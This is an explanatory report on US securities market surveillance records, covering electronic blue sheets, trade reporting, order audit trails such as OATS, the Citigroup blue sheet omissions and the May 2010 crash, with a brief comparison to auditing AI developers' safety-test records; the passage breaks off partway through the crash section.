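# Market surveillance data: from trade reports to the Consolidated Audit Trail, and what AI compliance checks would need

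## What market regulators need to see, and who holds the data

Market surveillance data are the records of orders and trades that let a regulator check whether people and firms in a securities market follow its rules. The top securities regulator in the United States is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency. Self-regulatory organizations (SROs), which are exchanges and associations that must by law enforce securities rules on their own members, do much of the daily policing. Trading is electronic, takes fractions of a second and happens in hundreds of places at once, so the SEC and SROs can't watch it directly and depend on the records firms keep and hand over.

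Regulators long worked from records that firms supplied on request and from partial audit trails, meaning time-ordered records of what happened to each order. In 2012 the SEC told the self-regulatory organizations (SROs) to build the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a database that collects and links order and trade records for US stocks and listed options across all markets. In November 2026 the SEC proposed to take the CAT over from the 29 exchanges and associations that run it, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Securities regulators have worked for decades on the problem that the firm under scrutiny also holds the evidence. Outsiders face the same problem when they try to check whether developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have kept their published commitments on safety testing and safeguards.

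### One purchase, from order to settlement

An investor wants to buy 500 shares of a company listed on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE). Her phone shows a quote, which gives the price at which someone will sell (say $20.02, with 300 shares on offer) and the best price any buyer will pay (say $20.00). When she taps "buy", she sends an order, but no shares change hands yet. An order is an instruction to her broker-dealer, a firm that trades securities for customers, for itself, or both. It can be a market order, which asks for the best price available now, or a limit order, which names the highest price she will pay.

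An investor's order goes first to the broker, though many investors assume it goes straight to the market. The broker then decides where to send it, a step known as routing. The SEC's investor guide *Executing an Order* says the broker can send it to the NYSE, another exchange, or a market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy or sell at publicly quoted prices and may pay the broker for sending it orders. The broker can also fill the order from its own firm's inventory. FINRA's *Where Do Stocks Trade?* adds two more options. One is the alternative trading system (ATS), an electronic venue that brings buyers and sellers together much as an exchange does but has no regulatory role. The other is the wholesaler, a market maker that serves other brokers. Some retail brokers send wholesalers all or much of their order flow, and a wholesaler may pass an order on again.

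Suppose the broker picks an exchange, which fills 300 shares at $20.02 and another 200 at $20.03. One order has produced two trades, or executions, and their prices and sizes go out on the consolidated tape, the public feed of trades in listed stocks. If she had sent a limit order at $20.01 instead, it might have waited on the exchange until she changed the price or cancelled it, without producing a trade. The tape would leave that order out because it carries only trades, and quotes often show only some of the orders that are waiting.

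Clearing comes next. DTCC's *The Lifecycle of a Trade* explains that the market's systems send the details to the National Securities Clearing Corporation (NSCC), which steps in between the two firms and completes the trade if either of them fails. The NSCC calculates the net money and shares each firm owes, and a sister company, the Depository Trust Company, moves the shares between their accounts. Since May 2024, the standard has been to finish all this on the next business day, according to FINRA's *Understanding Settlement Cycles*.

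The records of the trade are now split among several parties. The broker knows the investor's name and when her order arrived. The exchange knows to a fine fraction of a second when it received and matched the order, and which member firm sent it, but usually not for whom. The clearing house knows what each firm owed. In its *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), the SEC observed that clearing reports are end-of-day and often netted, so they typically serve only as a starting point for deciding whom to ask.

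### Who oversees whom

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 divides market oversight into tiers. The SEC supervises the exchanges and can also regulate broker-dealers directly. Each exchange is a self-regulatory organization (SRO), so it must obey the Act and enforce both the Act and its own rules on its members. The same duties apply to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the only national securities association and the main SRO for brokers. FINRA's *2026 Industry Snapshot* (FINRA, 2026) describes it as a private, not-for-profit membership organization that works under SEC supervision and is not part of the government. Its money comes mainly from fees, many of which its member firms pay. An SRO must generally file proposed rule changes with the SEC for public comment and review.

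This arrangement is awkward because exchanges are businesses as well as regulators. The three largest exchange groups are publicly traded companies that earn revenue from trading by the members they regulate. An ATS does not have this dual role. Its operator must be a broker-dealer that belongs to FINRA, and FINRA oversees it.

The SEC's power to demand records comes from section 17 of the Exchange Act (15 U.S.C. § 78q). Under subsection (a), exchanges, their members, broker-dealers, securities associations, clearing agencies and several other kinds of registered firms must make the records the SEC prescribes by rule, keep them for set periods, supply copies and file reports. Subsection (b) makes those records subject to reasonable examination "at any time, or from time to time", as the SEC deems necessary or appropriate in the public interest or to protect investors, and the SEC does not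 need to suspect anyone first. SROs have similar rules for their own members.

Section 17 lets the SEC inspect firms' records and decide what they must contain, so it can require records that no firm would keep for its own purposes. Ordinary investors are not on the section's list of those who must keep records, so regulators learn about them through their brokers, which must keep records of their accounts. The extent of the SEC's power is still disputed. The SEC maintains that section 17, together with section 11A on the national market system, allows it to direct the creation of the CAT, but litigants have challenged in court its authority to make the SROs build and operate it.

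### What misconduct leaves behind in the records

A regulator needs to know which records would reveal an offence to make good use of its right to demand them. In a June letter to the SEC about the future of the CAT, FINRA (2026) said it searches order and trade data for insider trading, front-running, spoofing, layering and brokers' failures to seek good prices for customers, among other things. Wash trades belong on the list too. Regulators need to see much more data to detect some of these offences than others.

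Insider trading means buying or selling on important information that the public lacks, in breach of a duty not to use it or pass it on. The trade itself usually looks ordinary. For example, somebody buys 5,000 shares on Monday, and on Wednesday the company announces a takeover. Trade records show the purchase, but the regulator needs the customer's name to connect the buyer with a lawyer on the deal, and facts from outside the market, such as phone logs or family ties, to show what the buyer knew. The regulator may also need data from other accounts and markets, because a careful insider may split the purchases between two brokers or buy options, which are contracts that give the right to buy or sell shares at a set price.

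A broker-dealer is front-running when it trades for its own benefit ahead of a customer's order that it expects to move the price. Say a pension fund orders 200,000 shares at ten o'clock, and two seconds later, before starting on the fund's order, the firm buys 5,000 for itself. From the trades alone, this looks like two unrelated purchases of the same stock. The evidence of front-running is that the firm already had the fund's order when it bought, so the regulator needs order records, accurate clocks, and the owner of each account.

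Spoofing means placing orders that the trader intends to cancel before they trade, to mislead others about supply or demand. Layering is a form of spoofing that uses several such orders at different prices. For example, a trader might want to sell 1,000 shares of a stock for more than the best bid of $20.00. She enters three buy orders of 5,000 shares each at $19.97, $19.98 and $19.99. Other traders, or their programs, respond to the apparent rise in demand by bidding $20.03. She sells to them and cancels all three orders. The only trade is an ordinary-looking sale of 1,000 shares at $20.03.

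Cancelled orders are central to layering and spoofing, and a record of executed trades omits them. The SEC says that electronic blue sheets, the trade records brokers send when a regulator asks, contain no routes, changes or cancellations, and that investigators of layering and spoofing use CAT data for those. Cancellations alone don't prove the offence, because honest traders also cancel orders throughout the day as prices move. Regulators also need the sequence of orders on both sides of the market and proof that one person was behind all of them.

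In a wash trade, the buyer and seller are ultimately the same owner. The trade doesn't change who owns the stock, but it adds to the published volume and can make a neglected stock look popular. Records of executed trades are enough to detect wash trades if the regulator can identify the owner on both sides. Otherwise they are very hard to detect, because an owner can sell through one broker and buy through another. Each broker then records a normal one-sided trade, and the exchange records a match between two different member firms.

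A broker can fail to seek the best price without deceiving anyone. Brokers owe their customers a duty of best execution, which means seeking the best terms reasonably available. The SEC's *Trade Execution* (2013) gives the example of a customer who sells 500 shares when the quote is $20. A venue that pays $20.05 brings in $10,025, which is $25 more than the quoted price would have, and few customers would notice the difference. To judge the broker, a regulator needs to know when the order arrived, where it went, what price it got and what other venues were offering at that moment. The regulator needs this for a large number of orders, because one poor result proves little and brokers must evaluate their orders in the aggregate. Brokers must also compare venues periodically, weighing the chance of a better price against the risk that the market moves during the wait. The regulator has little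 need for the customer's name in these cases, though it is essential for identifying a wash trade.

### Why no exchange or broker has the whole picture

Most of these cases depend on comparing records held by different firms, which is hard because US trading is spread across so many venues. *Monthly Equities and Options Market Metrics and Trends* (2026), from SIFMA, the trade association for broker-dealers, investment banks and asset managers, reports that Nasdaq, the busiest of 17 stock exchanges, accounted for 14.9% of the shares traded in February 2026. NYSE Arca had 10.4% and the NYSE itself 8.7%. Another 47.8% traded off exchange, across more than 30 ATSs and more than 200 other venues. Nasdaq's surveillance staff would therefore see about one share in seven if they worked only from their own market's records. Options add a further 67.2 million contracts a day, and FINRA says transactions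 in stocks and options commonly span several markets.

Exchanges and brokers each see only part of a trader's activity. An exchange sees orders from all its members, but only those that reach its own market. A broker can follow its customers' orders to any venue it chooses, but can't see what those customers do through another broker. If the trader in the spoofing example places her false orders on one exchange and her real one on another, staff at the first exchange will see some large buy orders that were cancelled without a trade, which happens constantly, and staff at the second will see a seller who got a good price.

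Legal authority is also divided. FINRA pointed out that neither it nor any exchange can compel every firm that now reports to the CAT to do so, and that no SRO has authority over another. It concluded that no single market or SRO could supply a full audit trail alone. FINRA was urging the SEC to take over the CAT's governance and funding, and a FINRA subsidiary runs the system under contract, so it has a stake in the matter. The market shares nonetheless support its conclusion.

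Pooling the data that markets already publish or sell does not close the gap. The SEC's MIDAS tool combines the public feeds with proprietary ones, but the SEC says the combined data still do not let regulators track an order from its origin through routing to its execution, change or cancellation.

### Four questions for any such system

Four questions help in judging any system meant to fill this gap, and they apply just as well to an AI developer's records of its safety tests.

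1. What does the system record? Trades with names attached can expose a wash trade, while spoofing stays hidden without the cancelled orders. Every further field costs money to collect and store, and names bring a risk to privacy besides.

2. Who reports it? Section 17 reaches registered firms, and a system built on it stops where they stop. FINRA notes that activity away from the regulated entities that must report would not be reportable to the CAT. Often, too, the firm that files the report is the one whose conduct is in question.

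3. How can anyone check the reports? Firms make mistakes, and some have reasons to leave things out. If the exchange that received an order keeps its own record of it, a regulator can compare that with the broker's version. A log that exists only in the broker's hands offers nothing to compare.

4. Who can use the data, and for what purpose? The SEC's 2012 rule requires the CAT to be open to the SEC and to every SRO for their regulatory work. More users means more eyes on cross-market misconduct, and also more people in a position to misuse or leak a record of everybody's trading.

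## Trade reports and records supplied on request

For several decades, when the SEC wanted to know who had traded a stock, it mailed questionnaires to broker-dealers, whose clerks filled them in by hand and mailed them back. People called the forms "blue sheets" after the colour of the paper. By the late 1980s trading had grown so much that the SEC and the SROs replaced the forms with a standard computer format, the electronic blue sheets (EBS). In 1988 and 1989 the SEC approved rules requiring members of the main exchanges and of FINRA's predecessor, the NASD, to use it.

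The SEC had no EBS rule of its own until it adopted Rule 17a-25 (SEC, 2001). The rule required broker-dealers to answer SEC staff requests electronically and added a few fields. Firms did not have to keep any new records, because other rules already required them to keep all this information.

### What a blue sheet contains

Under Rule 17a-25, a firm must supply these details for each trade the request covers:

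- the clearing numbers of the reporting firm and of the firm on the other side
- the symbol of the security
- the date
- the quantity, and whether the trade was a purchase, a sale or a short sale (a sale of shares the seller does not own)
- for options, whether the trade opened or closed a position
- the price
- the account number
- the exchange or other market where the trade took place

For a customer's trade, the firm adds the customer's name, address and tax number, the date the account opened, and the branch and salesperson numbers. It also states whether the broker solicited the order.

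The SEC also wanted the name of the customer's employer, which would help in insider trading cases. The Securities Industry Association, then the brokers' trade body, replied that many firms couldn't easily get this from the systems they used for blue sheets. The SEC dropped the field and said it could ask for the employer in follow-up inquiries, but its 2026 concept release still lists the employer among the required items.

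Another problem was double counting. If a hedge fund buys 10,000 shares through one broker, which forwards the trade to the fund's prime broker (the firm that keeps its master account), both firms report the trade when the SEC requests records, and the staff see 20,000 shares. The same happens when a broker buys in small lots through an "average price account" and passes the total on to its customers after the close. The SEC conceded that it might have counted some trades twice in past analyses. It first proposed that firms name the brokers or accounts at the other end of each transfer in their reports. After the industry objected to the cost, it settled for a flag that marks the type of transaction. The staff can use the flag to see that a trade may appear twice, but they must still find the duplicate.

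The SEC asked whether blue sheets could include the time of each execution, or at least a sequence number that would lead back to the order. Many brokers kept orders and trades in separate files with no automated link between them, and only the trade file fed the blue sheets. The SEC still thought sequence numbers could greatly speed up its work, but it again gave way and required neither the numbers nor the times.

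### From a price jump to a name

In the insider trading example, suppose the 5,000 shares cost $20 each on Monday and the price rose to $27 on Wednesday's takeover news. An SEC analyst looks back at the consolidated tape and notices that Monday's volume was three times the usual level. The tape has no names, so the analyst has to ask the brokers who traded.

1. The staff decide whom to ask. A daily clearing report lists the trades and volume in each stock by clearing firm, and the staff pick the firms that were most active in this one. A clearing firm settles trades and keeps the records, often for many smaller brokers besides itself.

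2. They send each firm a request for every purchase and sale of the stock over a review period, say the six weeks before the announcement. They may ask for the options too.

3. Each firm's software searches its account records, copies the matching trades into the standard format and sends the file to a central hub, which passes it to the SEC or to whichever SRO asked. Firms have ten business days.

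4. The staff merge the files, remove duplicates and look for odd accounts. Most of the buyers turn out to be index funds and regular traders. But one broker reports a purchase of 3,000 shares in an account that opened the previous Friday, and another reports 2,000 shares bought by a customer with the same tax number. Neither broker had solicited the order. The combined gain is $35,000.

5. The staff compare the name with a list of the people who knew about the deal. If the buyer shares an address with a lawyer who worked on it, they can ask for phone and bank records.

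Blue sheets do this job well. The tax number linked two accounts that neither broker could have connected, and the date the account opened gave the staff a reason to look more closely. A more careful insider could have used a cousin's account, or a broker whose clearing firm wasn't active enough in the stock to receive a request. Somebody also had to notice the price move first, because blue sheets arrive only after a regulator has decided what to ask about.

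The SEC alone sends about 10,807 requests a year and receives roughly 213,000 responses, or about 20 per request, according to its *Federal Register 30 Day Notice* (2025). The SEC had estimated that an electronic response takes a firm eight minutes. It raised the estimate to ten after the Financial Information Forum (FIF), an industry group of brokers, exchanges and technology vendors, said the real figure was much higher.

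FIF also argued that the CAT had made EBS redundant. The SEC disagreed because EBS covers bonds, older trades, and branch and salesperson numbers that the CAT lacks. Regulators also depend on EBS again for customers' names, since the CAT no longer collects them.

### What blue sheets leave out

A blue sheet contains no information from before a trade was executed. The investor who bought 500 shares in the first example would appear as two purchases. From the blue sheet, the staff could not tell when her order reached the broker, where the broker sent it first, or what other venues were quoting. If she had placed a limit order and cancelled it an hour later, the order would not appear.

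The missing order data matters little in wash trade cases, but front-running and spoofing cases depend on it. Regulators had to get it from separate order audit trails, which had their own problems.

Even for executed trades, EBS is less useful for large inquiries. The SEC found in 2001 that it worked well for one or two securities over a limited time, but fell short when staff tried to reconstruct a whole market after a sharp fall. With many stocks and heavy volume, they could not reliably add up what each participant had done.

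### Fifteen years of missing trades at Citigroup

All of this assumes the firm sends everything the regulator asks for. Citigroup's US broker-dealer, Citigroup Global Markets, did not do so between May 1999 and April 2014, and for almost all of that time neither the firm nor the SEC knew.

The cause was a small programming error, described in the SEC's *In the Matter of Citigroup Global Markets, Inc* (2016). Citigroup's blue sheet software had to skip test trades, so programmers gave those trades branch codes from 089 to 100 and set the software to ignore that range. In 1998 the firm began to run out of numbers and introduced branch codes with letters, such as 10B and 10C. The software treated letters as lower than zero, so it read 10B as less than 100 and placed it in the test range. As a result, it left out real customer trades from eleven branch codes.

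| | Affected submissions | Missing trades |
|---|---|---|
| To the SEC | 2,382 | 26,810 |
| To all regulators | 3,528 | 34,412 |

The trades missing from the SEC's files covered more than 291 million shares and options. Each affected request was missing about 11 trades on average, few enough to go unnoticed in a long blue sheet.

Citigroup found the error by chance. In April 2014 the SEC asked for trades in a large number of options series, and the operations staff needed technical help to enter all the series. While helping, the technicians noticed that a trade was missing from the response. They fixed the code within days. The operations group then reviewed submissions back to 2010, though it knew the problem might go back to 1998, and told the compliance department in July. Almost nothing happened for the next four months. The committee that decides what to report to regulators learned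 of the error in December, and the SEC learned of it in January 2015, nine months after the discovery. Citigroup sent the missing data in April.

The firm admitted the facts, accepted a censure and paid $7 million. The SEC said the omissions may have affected numerous investigations but named none, so outsiders can't tell whether they let an insider trader get away.

Before 2013 Citigroup had mostly checked its blue sheets when a rule changed or a regulator queried a particular file. The controls it added that year also failed to catch the error. Afterwards it began a daily comparison, for every request, between the number of trades that might qualify and the number it sent, and it checked samples by hand. This is a sensible control, long used in accounting, but it still relies on the firm to check its own work.

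The SEC might have been able to catch the error from outside the firm. Each blue sheet row names the clearing firm on the other side, so a trade missing from Citigroup's file might have appeared in another firm's. The daily clearing reports also give trade counts by firm, which could be compared with the file. But double reporting makes both comparisons less reliable, and the staff were using the data to look for suspicious customers and had no particular reason to doubt the file.

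### Large traders

Blue sheets also work poorly for a fund manager who trades through a dozen brokers on behalf of several legal entities. Congress authorised a reporting system for such traders in 1990, but in 2001 the SEC still thought that improving the electronic blue sheet (EBS) system would be cheaper. It did not adopt the large trader rule, Rule 13h-1, until 2011.

A large trader is a person or firm that controls the trading in one or more accounts and whose transactions in exchange-listed stocks and options reach either of these levels:

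- 2 million shares or $20 million in a calendar day
- 20 million shares or $200 million in a calendar month

A trader qualifies by reaching any one of the four figures. At $20 a share, a purchase of 1 million shares meets the daily dollar test, although it is only half the number required by the daily share test. The trader then files Form 13H with the SEC, receives an identification number and gives it to every broker it uses. The brokers attach the number to the trader's transactions in their records, and the SEC can request those transactions through EBS. The rule also added the time of execution to the blue sheet format, a decade after the industry had persuaded the SEC to leave it out.

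The rule relies on large traders to identify themselves. As a backstop, a broker must keep and report records on an unregistered customer if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer is a large trader. But a broker only has to count the trades it handles itself. If a customer buys 1.2 million shares at $10 through each of two brokers on the same day, the total is 2.4 million shares and $24 million, which is over both daily limits. Each broker sees only half of that, which is under both limits, so neither has reason to act. FIF called this approach ineffective, and it is hard to disagree on this point. It wanted the SEC to find such traders itself by using the CAT, which can link one customer's accounts at different brokers.

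In its 2026 concept release, the SEC asked whether to raise all four thresholds fivefold, to 10 million shares or $100 million a day and 100 million shares or $1 billion a month. This would spare some firms the paperwork but leave the SEC with fewer names to start from when a market falls sharply.

### Positions and clearing reports

Regulators also receive other reports every day without requesting them. Most of these come from clearing and record totals. The NSCC supplies them for stocks, and the Options Clearing Corporation (OCC) supplies them for options.

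| Daily report | What it contains | Names customers? |
|---|---|---|
| NSCC equity cleared report | Number of trades and volume in each stock, by clearing firm | No |
| OCC trades report | Similar data for options | No |
| OCC end-of-day positions file | Total positions of customers, firms and market makers, each as a group | No |
| Large Options Position Report | Positions in each option at the start and end of the day, by customer and account | Yes |

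Unlike blue sheets, which brokers supply on request, Large Options Position Reports are filed routinely. Under FINRA's rules, brokers file them for accounts that hold 200 or more contracts on the same side of the market in one underlying stock. Regulators use the reports to enforce limits on position size, and they can also shorten an insider trading inquiry. Suppose a customer who has never traded options holds 3,000 contracts that pay off if the stock rises, and takeover news comes the next morning. Regulators already have the customer's name on file and don't need a blue sheet to get it.

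A position report misses whatever happens between snapshots. A trader who buys 3,000 contracts at ten o'clock and sells them at two ends the day with the same position she started with. Clearing reports include both trades, but according to the SEC's *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission* (2023), they do not identify the customer and, like blue sheets, cover only executions.

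### Trade reports that arrive without a request

The second of the older methods is continuous trade reporting, in which firms report every trade soon after it happens. An exchange automatically reports trades on its own market to the consolidated tape. Off-exchange trades, which made up nearly half of US share volume in early 2026, reach the tape through trade reporting facilities that FINRA operates jointly with Nasdaq and the NYSE. During market hours, a broker must report an off-exchange trade in a listed stock as soon as practicable and no later than ten seconds after execution.

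When a wholesaler fills a retail customer's order for 200 shares from its own inventory, it sends the symbol, quantity, price and time to a trade reporting facility. Within moments the trade appears on the tape, where everyone can see that 200 shares changed hands off exchange at that price. FINRA also learns which firm reported the trade, but not who the customer was or when the order arrived.

Bonds trade mostly through dealers who quote prices to customers one at a time, so for a long time only the two parties to a trade knew its price. In 2002 the NASD launched a separate system for bonds, the Trade Reporting and Compliance Engine (TRACE), which collects reports of these trades and publishes most of the prices. Firms have long had 15 minutes to report a corporate bond trade. In 2024 the SEC approved cutting this to one minute, starting on a date FINRA would set, with more time for trades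 arranged manually and for firms that trade little. Reports of municipal bond trades go to a similar system run by the Municipal Securities Rulemaking Board, which writes the rules for that market.

One advantage of TRACE over blue sheets is that when two dealers trade with each other, both must report, so FINRA can match the reports and ask about any left unmatched. An error like Citigroup's would leave many reports unmatched. When a dealer trades with a customer, though, only the dealer reports, and it identifies the other party only as a customer. Regulators then need blue sheets to find out who the customer was.

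Trade reporting is useful because it is fast and public. Investors use the prices to judge whether they got a fair deal, and regulators can spot an odd price within minutes. But the reports contain little detail, and some firms want them to contain even less. The SEC notes that the Principal Traders Group, which represents firms that trade with their own money, wants to stop sending regulatory information to the trade reporting facilities because it overlaps with the CAT.

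### The European and British design

The United States ended up with fast trade reports that lack customers' names, which are supplied in slower blue sheets. The European Union uses a single report that covers both the trade and the customer. Under its Markets in Financial Instruments Regulation, in force since 2018, an investment firm that executes a trade must send the national regulator a 65-field report by the end of the next working day. Prices are published separately and much faster. The report identifies a person by a national identity number or similar code, and a company by a standard international code. If the firm made the investment decision, the report also identifies the person or algorithm responsible. Britain kept these rules when it left the EU, and firms there report to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA).

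In the takeover example, this design saves weeks. A regulator that notices Monday's unusual volume on Wednesday can look up the buyers by name that afternoon, without choosing which brokers to ask or waiting ten business days. It can also look for a buyer's trades in other stocks before other announcements, which would take a new round of requests under EBS.

Firms and trading venues must keep their order records for five years and produce them on request, but unlike trade reports, these records are not sent to the regulator every day. A regulator investigating a spoofer therefore starts with the sale of 1,000 shares and must ask each venue for the cancelled orders, much as the SEC once asked brokers for trades. EU and British law also require venues and firms to look for suspicious orders and report them. A venue can do this for its own market, but it is no better placed than a US exchange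 to detect a spoofer who places false orders on one market and the real one on another.

The regime also deals with Citigroup's problem more directly by requiring firms to regularly compare their own trading records with samples of the data that the regulator received. This comparison should reveal a filter that drops one branch's trades, provided the firm uses the original trading records and not the output of the same faulty software.

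The complaint in Europe is about cost and duplication, since a single derivatives trade can fall under several reporting regimes with different formats. In June 2025 the European Securities and Markets Authority, which coordinates the national regulators, asked for evidence on how to simplify and merge them. The FCA went further in November 2025 and proposed cutting the 65 fields to 52. It would also drop foreign exchange derivatives from the regime and require firms to correct errors going back three years instead of five. If an error had run for fifteen years, the firm would not have to correct the first twelve years of reports. The FCA did not propose to collect order records centrally, so British investigators would still have to ask for them.

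## Order audit trails and the difficulty of joining them

US regulators began to collect order records routinely in the 1990s, after a scandal on Nasdaq, which was then a dealer market run by the NASD, FINRA's predecessor. Stocks traded in eighths of a dollar, but by convention dealers quoted many of them only in quarters. This kept the spread, the gap between a dealer's buying and selling prices, at 25 cents or more. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them at unchanged quotes lost at least $250, compared with $125 at a spread of one eighth.

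In a settled order, the SEC (1996) found that the NASD had seen signs of this by 1990 but had not properly investigated. The signs included evidence that dealers retaliated against rivals who offered better prices. Many dealers also refused to trade at the prices they had posted, or reported their trades late. The SEC attributed the NASD's failures partly to the dealers' influence over its regulatory work. It censured the NASD but sought no fine, because the NASD had committed $100 million to better surveillance and more staff.

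### Three settlements, three audit trails

A regulator needs precise order records to catch a dealer who refuses to honor a quote, because the rule excuses a dealer who changed the quote before the order arrived. If a dealer raised its selling price at 10:15:20 and the customer's order ticket reads "10:15", nobody can tell from the ticket whether the order arrived before the change. In their own investigation, SEC staff found that order tickets were often missing, that firms kept poor records of telephone orders, and that one firm's time stamps left out the seconds.

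The settlement therefore gave the NASD 24 months to build an audit trail that followed each order from the broker's first contact with the customer until the order was executed or cancelled. The NASD also had to synchronize the clocks used for the trail across Nasdaq. It responded with the Order Audit Trail System (OATS), whose rules the SEC approved in March 1998.

Besides missing some data, the NASD used its surveillance tools selectively. Its staff used computer reports to list firms that traded heavily through Nasdaq's automatic system for small orders, a practice dealers hated. They never used the same tools to list dealers who often reported trades late.

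Other markets followed in much the same way. After a 1999 settlement over its supervision of floor brokers, the NYSE built its own Order Tracking System (OTS), similar in scope to OATS. The SEC's *Certain Activities of Options Exchanges* (2000) censured the American, Chicago Board, Pacific and Philadelphia exchanges for avoiding competition to list the same options and for doing little or no automated checking of whether members reported trades on time.

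These exchanges had to build the Consolidated Options Audit Trail System (COATS) together, in five steps. They had six months to synchronize their clocks, nine to start merging their trade data daily in a common format, twelve to add quotes, eighteen to add electronic orders, and twenty-four to add all other orders. They finished in 2005, about three years after the original deadline. But in 2012 the SEC observed that each options exchange still kept its own COATS trail, with its own format and extra fields.

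### Inside an OATS report

OATS required firms to report whenever they received, originated, changed, cancelled or executed an order, or sent it to another firm or department. Each report included the date and time, the firm's market symbol, an order identifier, and details of the event, such as the number of shares and any limit price. Firms had to record this information by the end of each business day and generally sent it to the NASD, later FINRA, the same day.

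Suppose the investor's order for 500 shares goes to broker A, which passes it to wholesaler B, and B fills it from its own inventory. The firms would file reports like these, with invented identifiers:

| Time | Reporting firm | Event | Identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:01 | A | Receives order to buy 500 | Order A17 |
| 10:00:02 | A | Sends order to B | Order A17, route R5 |
| 10:00:02 | B | Receives order from A | Order B902, route R5 |
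| 10:00:03 | B | Executes 500 at $20.02 | Order B902, trade T44 |

Each firm gives the order its own identifier, which has to be unique only within that firm and day. The route identifier, R5, appears in both firms' reports and shows that A17 and B902 refer to the same order. If the investor changes her order, the firm assigns a new identifier and reports it with the old one, so the records stay linked.

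The last link, the number T44, connects the order reports to the trade report. The SEC (1997) published the NASD's plan to combine order reports with Nasdaq's quotes and with the trade reports that firms already sent to another NASD system. With these records combined, FINRA can compare the price the investor got with the quotes at 10:00:01, when her order arrived, which is most of what it needs for a best execution case.

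OATS had some large gaps. It left out orders that dealers placed for themselves in the ordinary course of making markets, required timestamps only to the second, and did not name the customer.

Checking and correcting the reports also took days. According to the SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012), the release that adopted the rule behind the CAT, FINRA ran more than 152 checks on every order event, or over 40 billion checks a day. It rejected almost 425,000 reports on an average day. FINRA took about 24 hours to find formatting errors and another two business days to find contradictions within a firm's reports. Firms then had up to five business days to make corrections. FINRA usually waited five business days before it began surveillance across firms.

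Some errors stayed in the record permanently. If A reported sending an order to B and B never reported receiving it, FINRA marked the record as unmatched, but neither firm had to fix it. In the winter of 2011–12, about 0.5% of each day's events were unmatched. At 152 checks per event, 40 billion checks implies roughly 260 million events, so 0.5% would be more than a million unmatched events a day. Over a longer 26-month period, the rate was more than twice as high.

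Firms could also leave orders out, as they could with blue sheets. *NASD sanctions 18 firms for OATS violations* (Langton, 2004) reported that one of the firms, SG Cowen, paid an $800,000 fine for failing to report millions of orders. As with TRACE, matching could expose a missing report only if a second firm also had to report, so it could not reveal missing reports of orders that a firm received from a customer and filled itself.

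### Attempts to share and merge the trails

The markets' oldest arrangement for sharing data was the Intermarket Surveillance Group (ISG), a voluntary body formed in 1983 whose members included all the US stock and options exchanges and the NASD. Members shared audit trail data with each other, and a central processor combined some of it into a report called the Consolidated Equity Audit Trail.

In 2003 Nasdaq complained to the SEC that the ISG's data arrived two days late, identified only clearing firms, and carried times from unsynchronized clocks. It asked the SEC to make every market that traded Nasdaq stocks adopt a trail identical to OATS, but no common trail resulted. The SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2010), the release that first proposed the CAT, describes the replies to Nasdaq's request. Citigroup and Goldman Sachs favored a uniform trail, partly because brokers could then send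 the same data to every market. The NYSE preferred to link the existing trails as the ISG did. The Cincinnati Stock Exchange wanted each market to be free to design a trail suited to its own trading, and the ISG said no other market had complained about its data.

FINRA and the NYSE's parent company later told the SEC that nobody validated the ISG trail's data, that some fields were optional, and that no agreement bound members to send data on time. The trail also left out orders at prices worse than the best on each market. In the layering example, it would have omitted all three false buy orders, since each was below the best bid.

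FINRA made more progress in joining the data through regulatory services agreements. Under these contracts, it carried out surveillance for several exchanges and merged the order and trade data they supplied with OATS. In 2010 the SEC also approved extending OATS from Nasdaq and over-the-counter stocks to all exchange-listed stocks, and in 2011 the NYSE's exchanges let members who reported to OATS stop reporting to OTS.

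By 2012 this merged data was probably the best view of US stock trading that any regulator had. About 2% of the OATS records on exchange orders still had no match in the exchanges' data. This gap hardly affects measurements of a firm's overall trading, but a spoofing case can depend on a single cancellation, and the failures may not be random. The merged data also excluded options and any exchange without a contract. FINRA held the data, so the SEC and other SROs had to request what they wanted and could wait days or weeks for it.

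### Why the records would not join

The most basic obstacle was the lack of a shared identifier. Suppose a broker sends an order to one exchange, which calls it 7731 and forwards it to a second exchange, which calls it 40218. No rule required the second exchange to keep the first number, and its records might not show which broker the order originally came from. An investigator had to match the records by stock, size, price and time. In a busy stock, many orders for 500 shares can arrive within a second. If the broker had split an order for 10,000 shares into 40 pieces, the sizes would not match either.

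Differences in format made the audit trails even harder to join. Some exchanges required detailed reports like those in OATS, while others only told members to keep the ordinary business records that section 17 requires. Before comparing files, staff had to convert them to one format, which could introduce new errors. The SEC has also noted that a field two sources share may be too coarse to link their records, as when one gives the time in milliseconds and the other only in seconds.

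Differences between exchanges' clocks could reverse the recorded order of events. Suppose a spoofer sells on exchange B at 10:00:00.300 and cancels her false buy orders on exchange A 50 milliseconds later. If B's clock runs half a second fast, B records the sale at 10:00:00.800. The combined record then shows her cancelling before she sells, which looks much less like spoofing.

None of the trails identified customers across brokers. Most identified only the broker handling the order, so surveillance software could analyze only the combined activity of all that broker's customers. One customer's cancelled purchases and another's sale could look like spoofing by a single trader, and a real spoofer's orders could be hard to pick out from those of other customers. To find out who was behind an order, staff had to check the blue sheets, which at the time lacked execution times for most trades,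 and then the broker's own records. The SEC said this could take many months, and that investigators sometimes gave up on establishing when a trade took place.

Before proposing a new system, the SEC considered two cheaper options: standardizing the existing audit trails, and giving regulators access to each other's. It rejected both because staff would still have had to search several databases and piece the results together. That reasoning seems right for access alone, which would not have supplied missing identifiers. It is weaker for standardizing, since common identifiers and synchronized clocks would have removed much of the difficulty even without a central database.

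### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices fell about 5% in five minutes and then recovered. More than 300 stocks and exchange-traded funds fell by over 60%. Some shares that had been worth $30 or more moments earlier sold for a penny or less.

Many traders suspected that buyers had suddenly withdrawn from the market. To test this, regulators needed the order books, which list the orders waiting to trade at each price. An order book can show whether there were orders to buy 50,000 shares just below the market price or only 500, while an index of trades shows only that the price fell.

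The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, had the easier job. It studied the full order book of the E-Mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. By early July its staff had a second-by-second account showing that buy orders had almost vanished as prices fell.

SEC staff needed the order books for thousands of stocks, each trading in many places. They first requested data from exchanges that sold order books or could easily assemble them, but this did not cover the whole market. They tried to fill the gaps with OATS and the exchanges' audit trails. They could link enough records to show the trading in a particular stock, but they could not rebuild accurate order books, for two main reasons.

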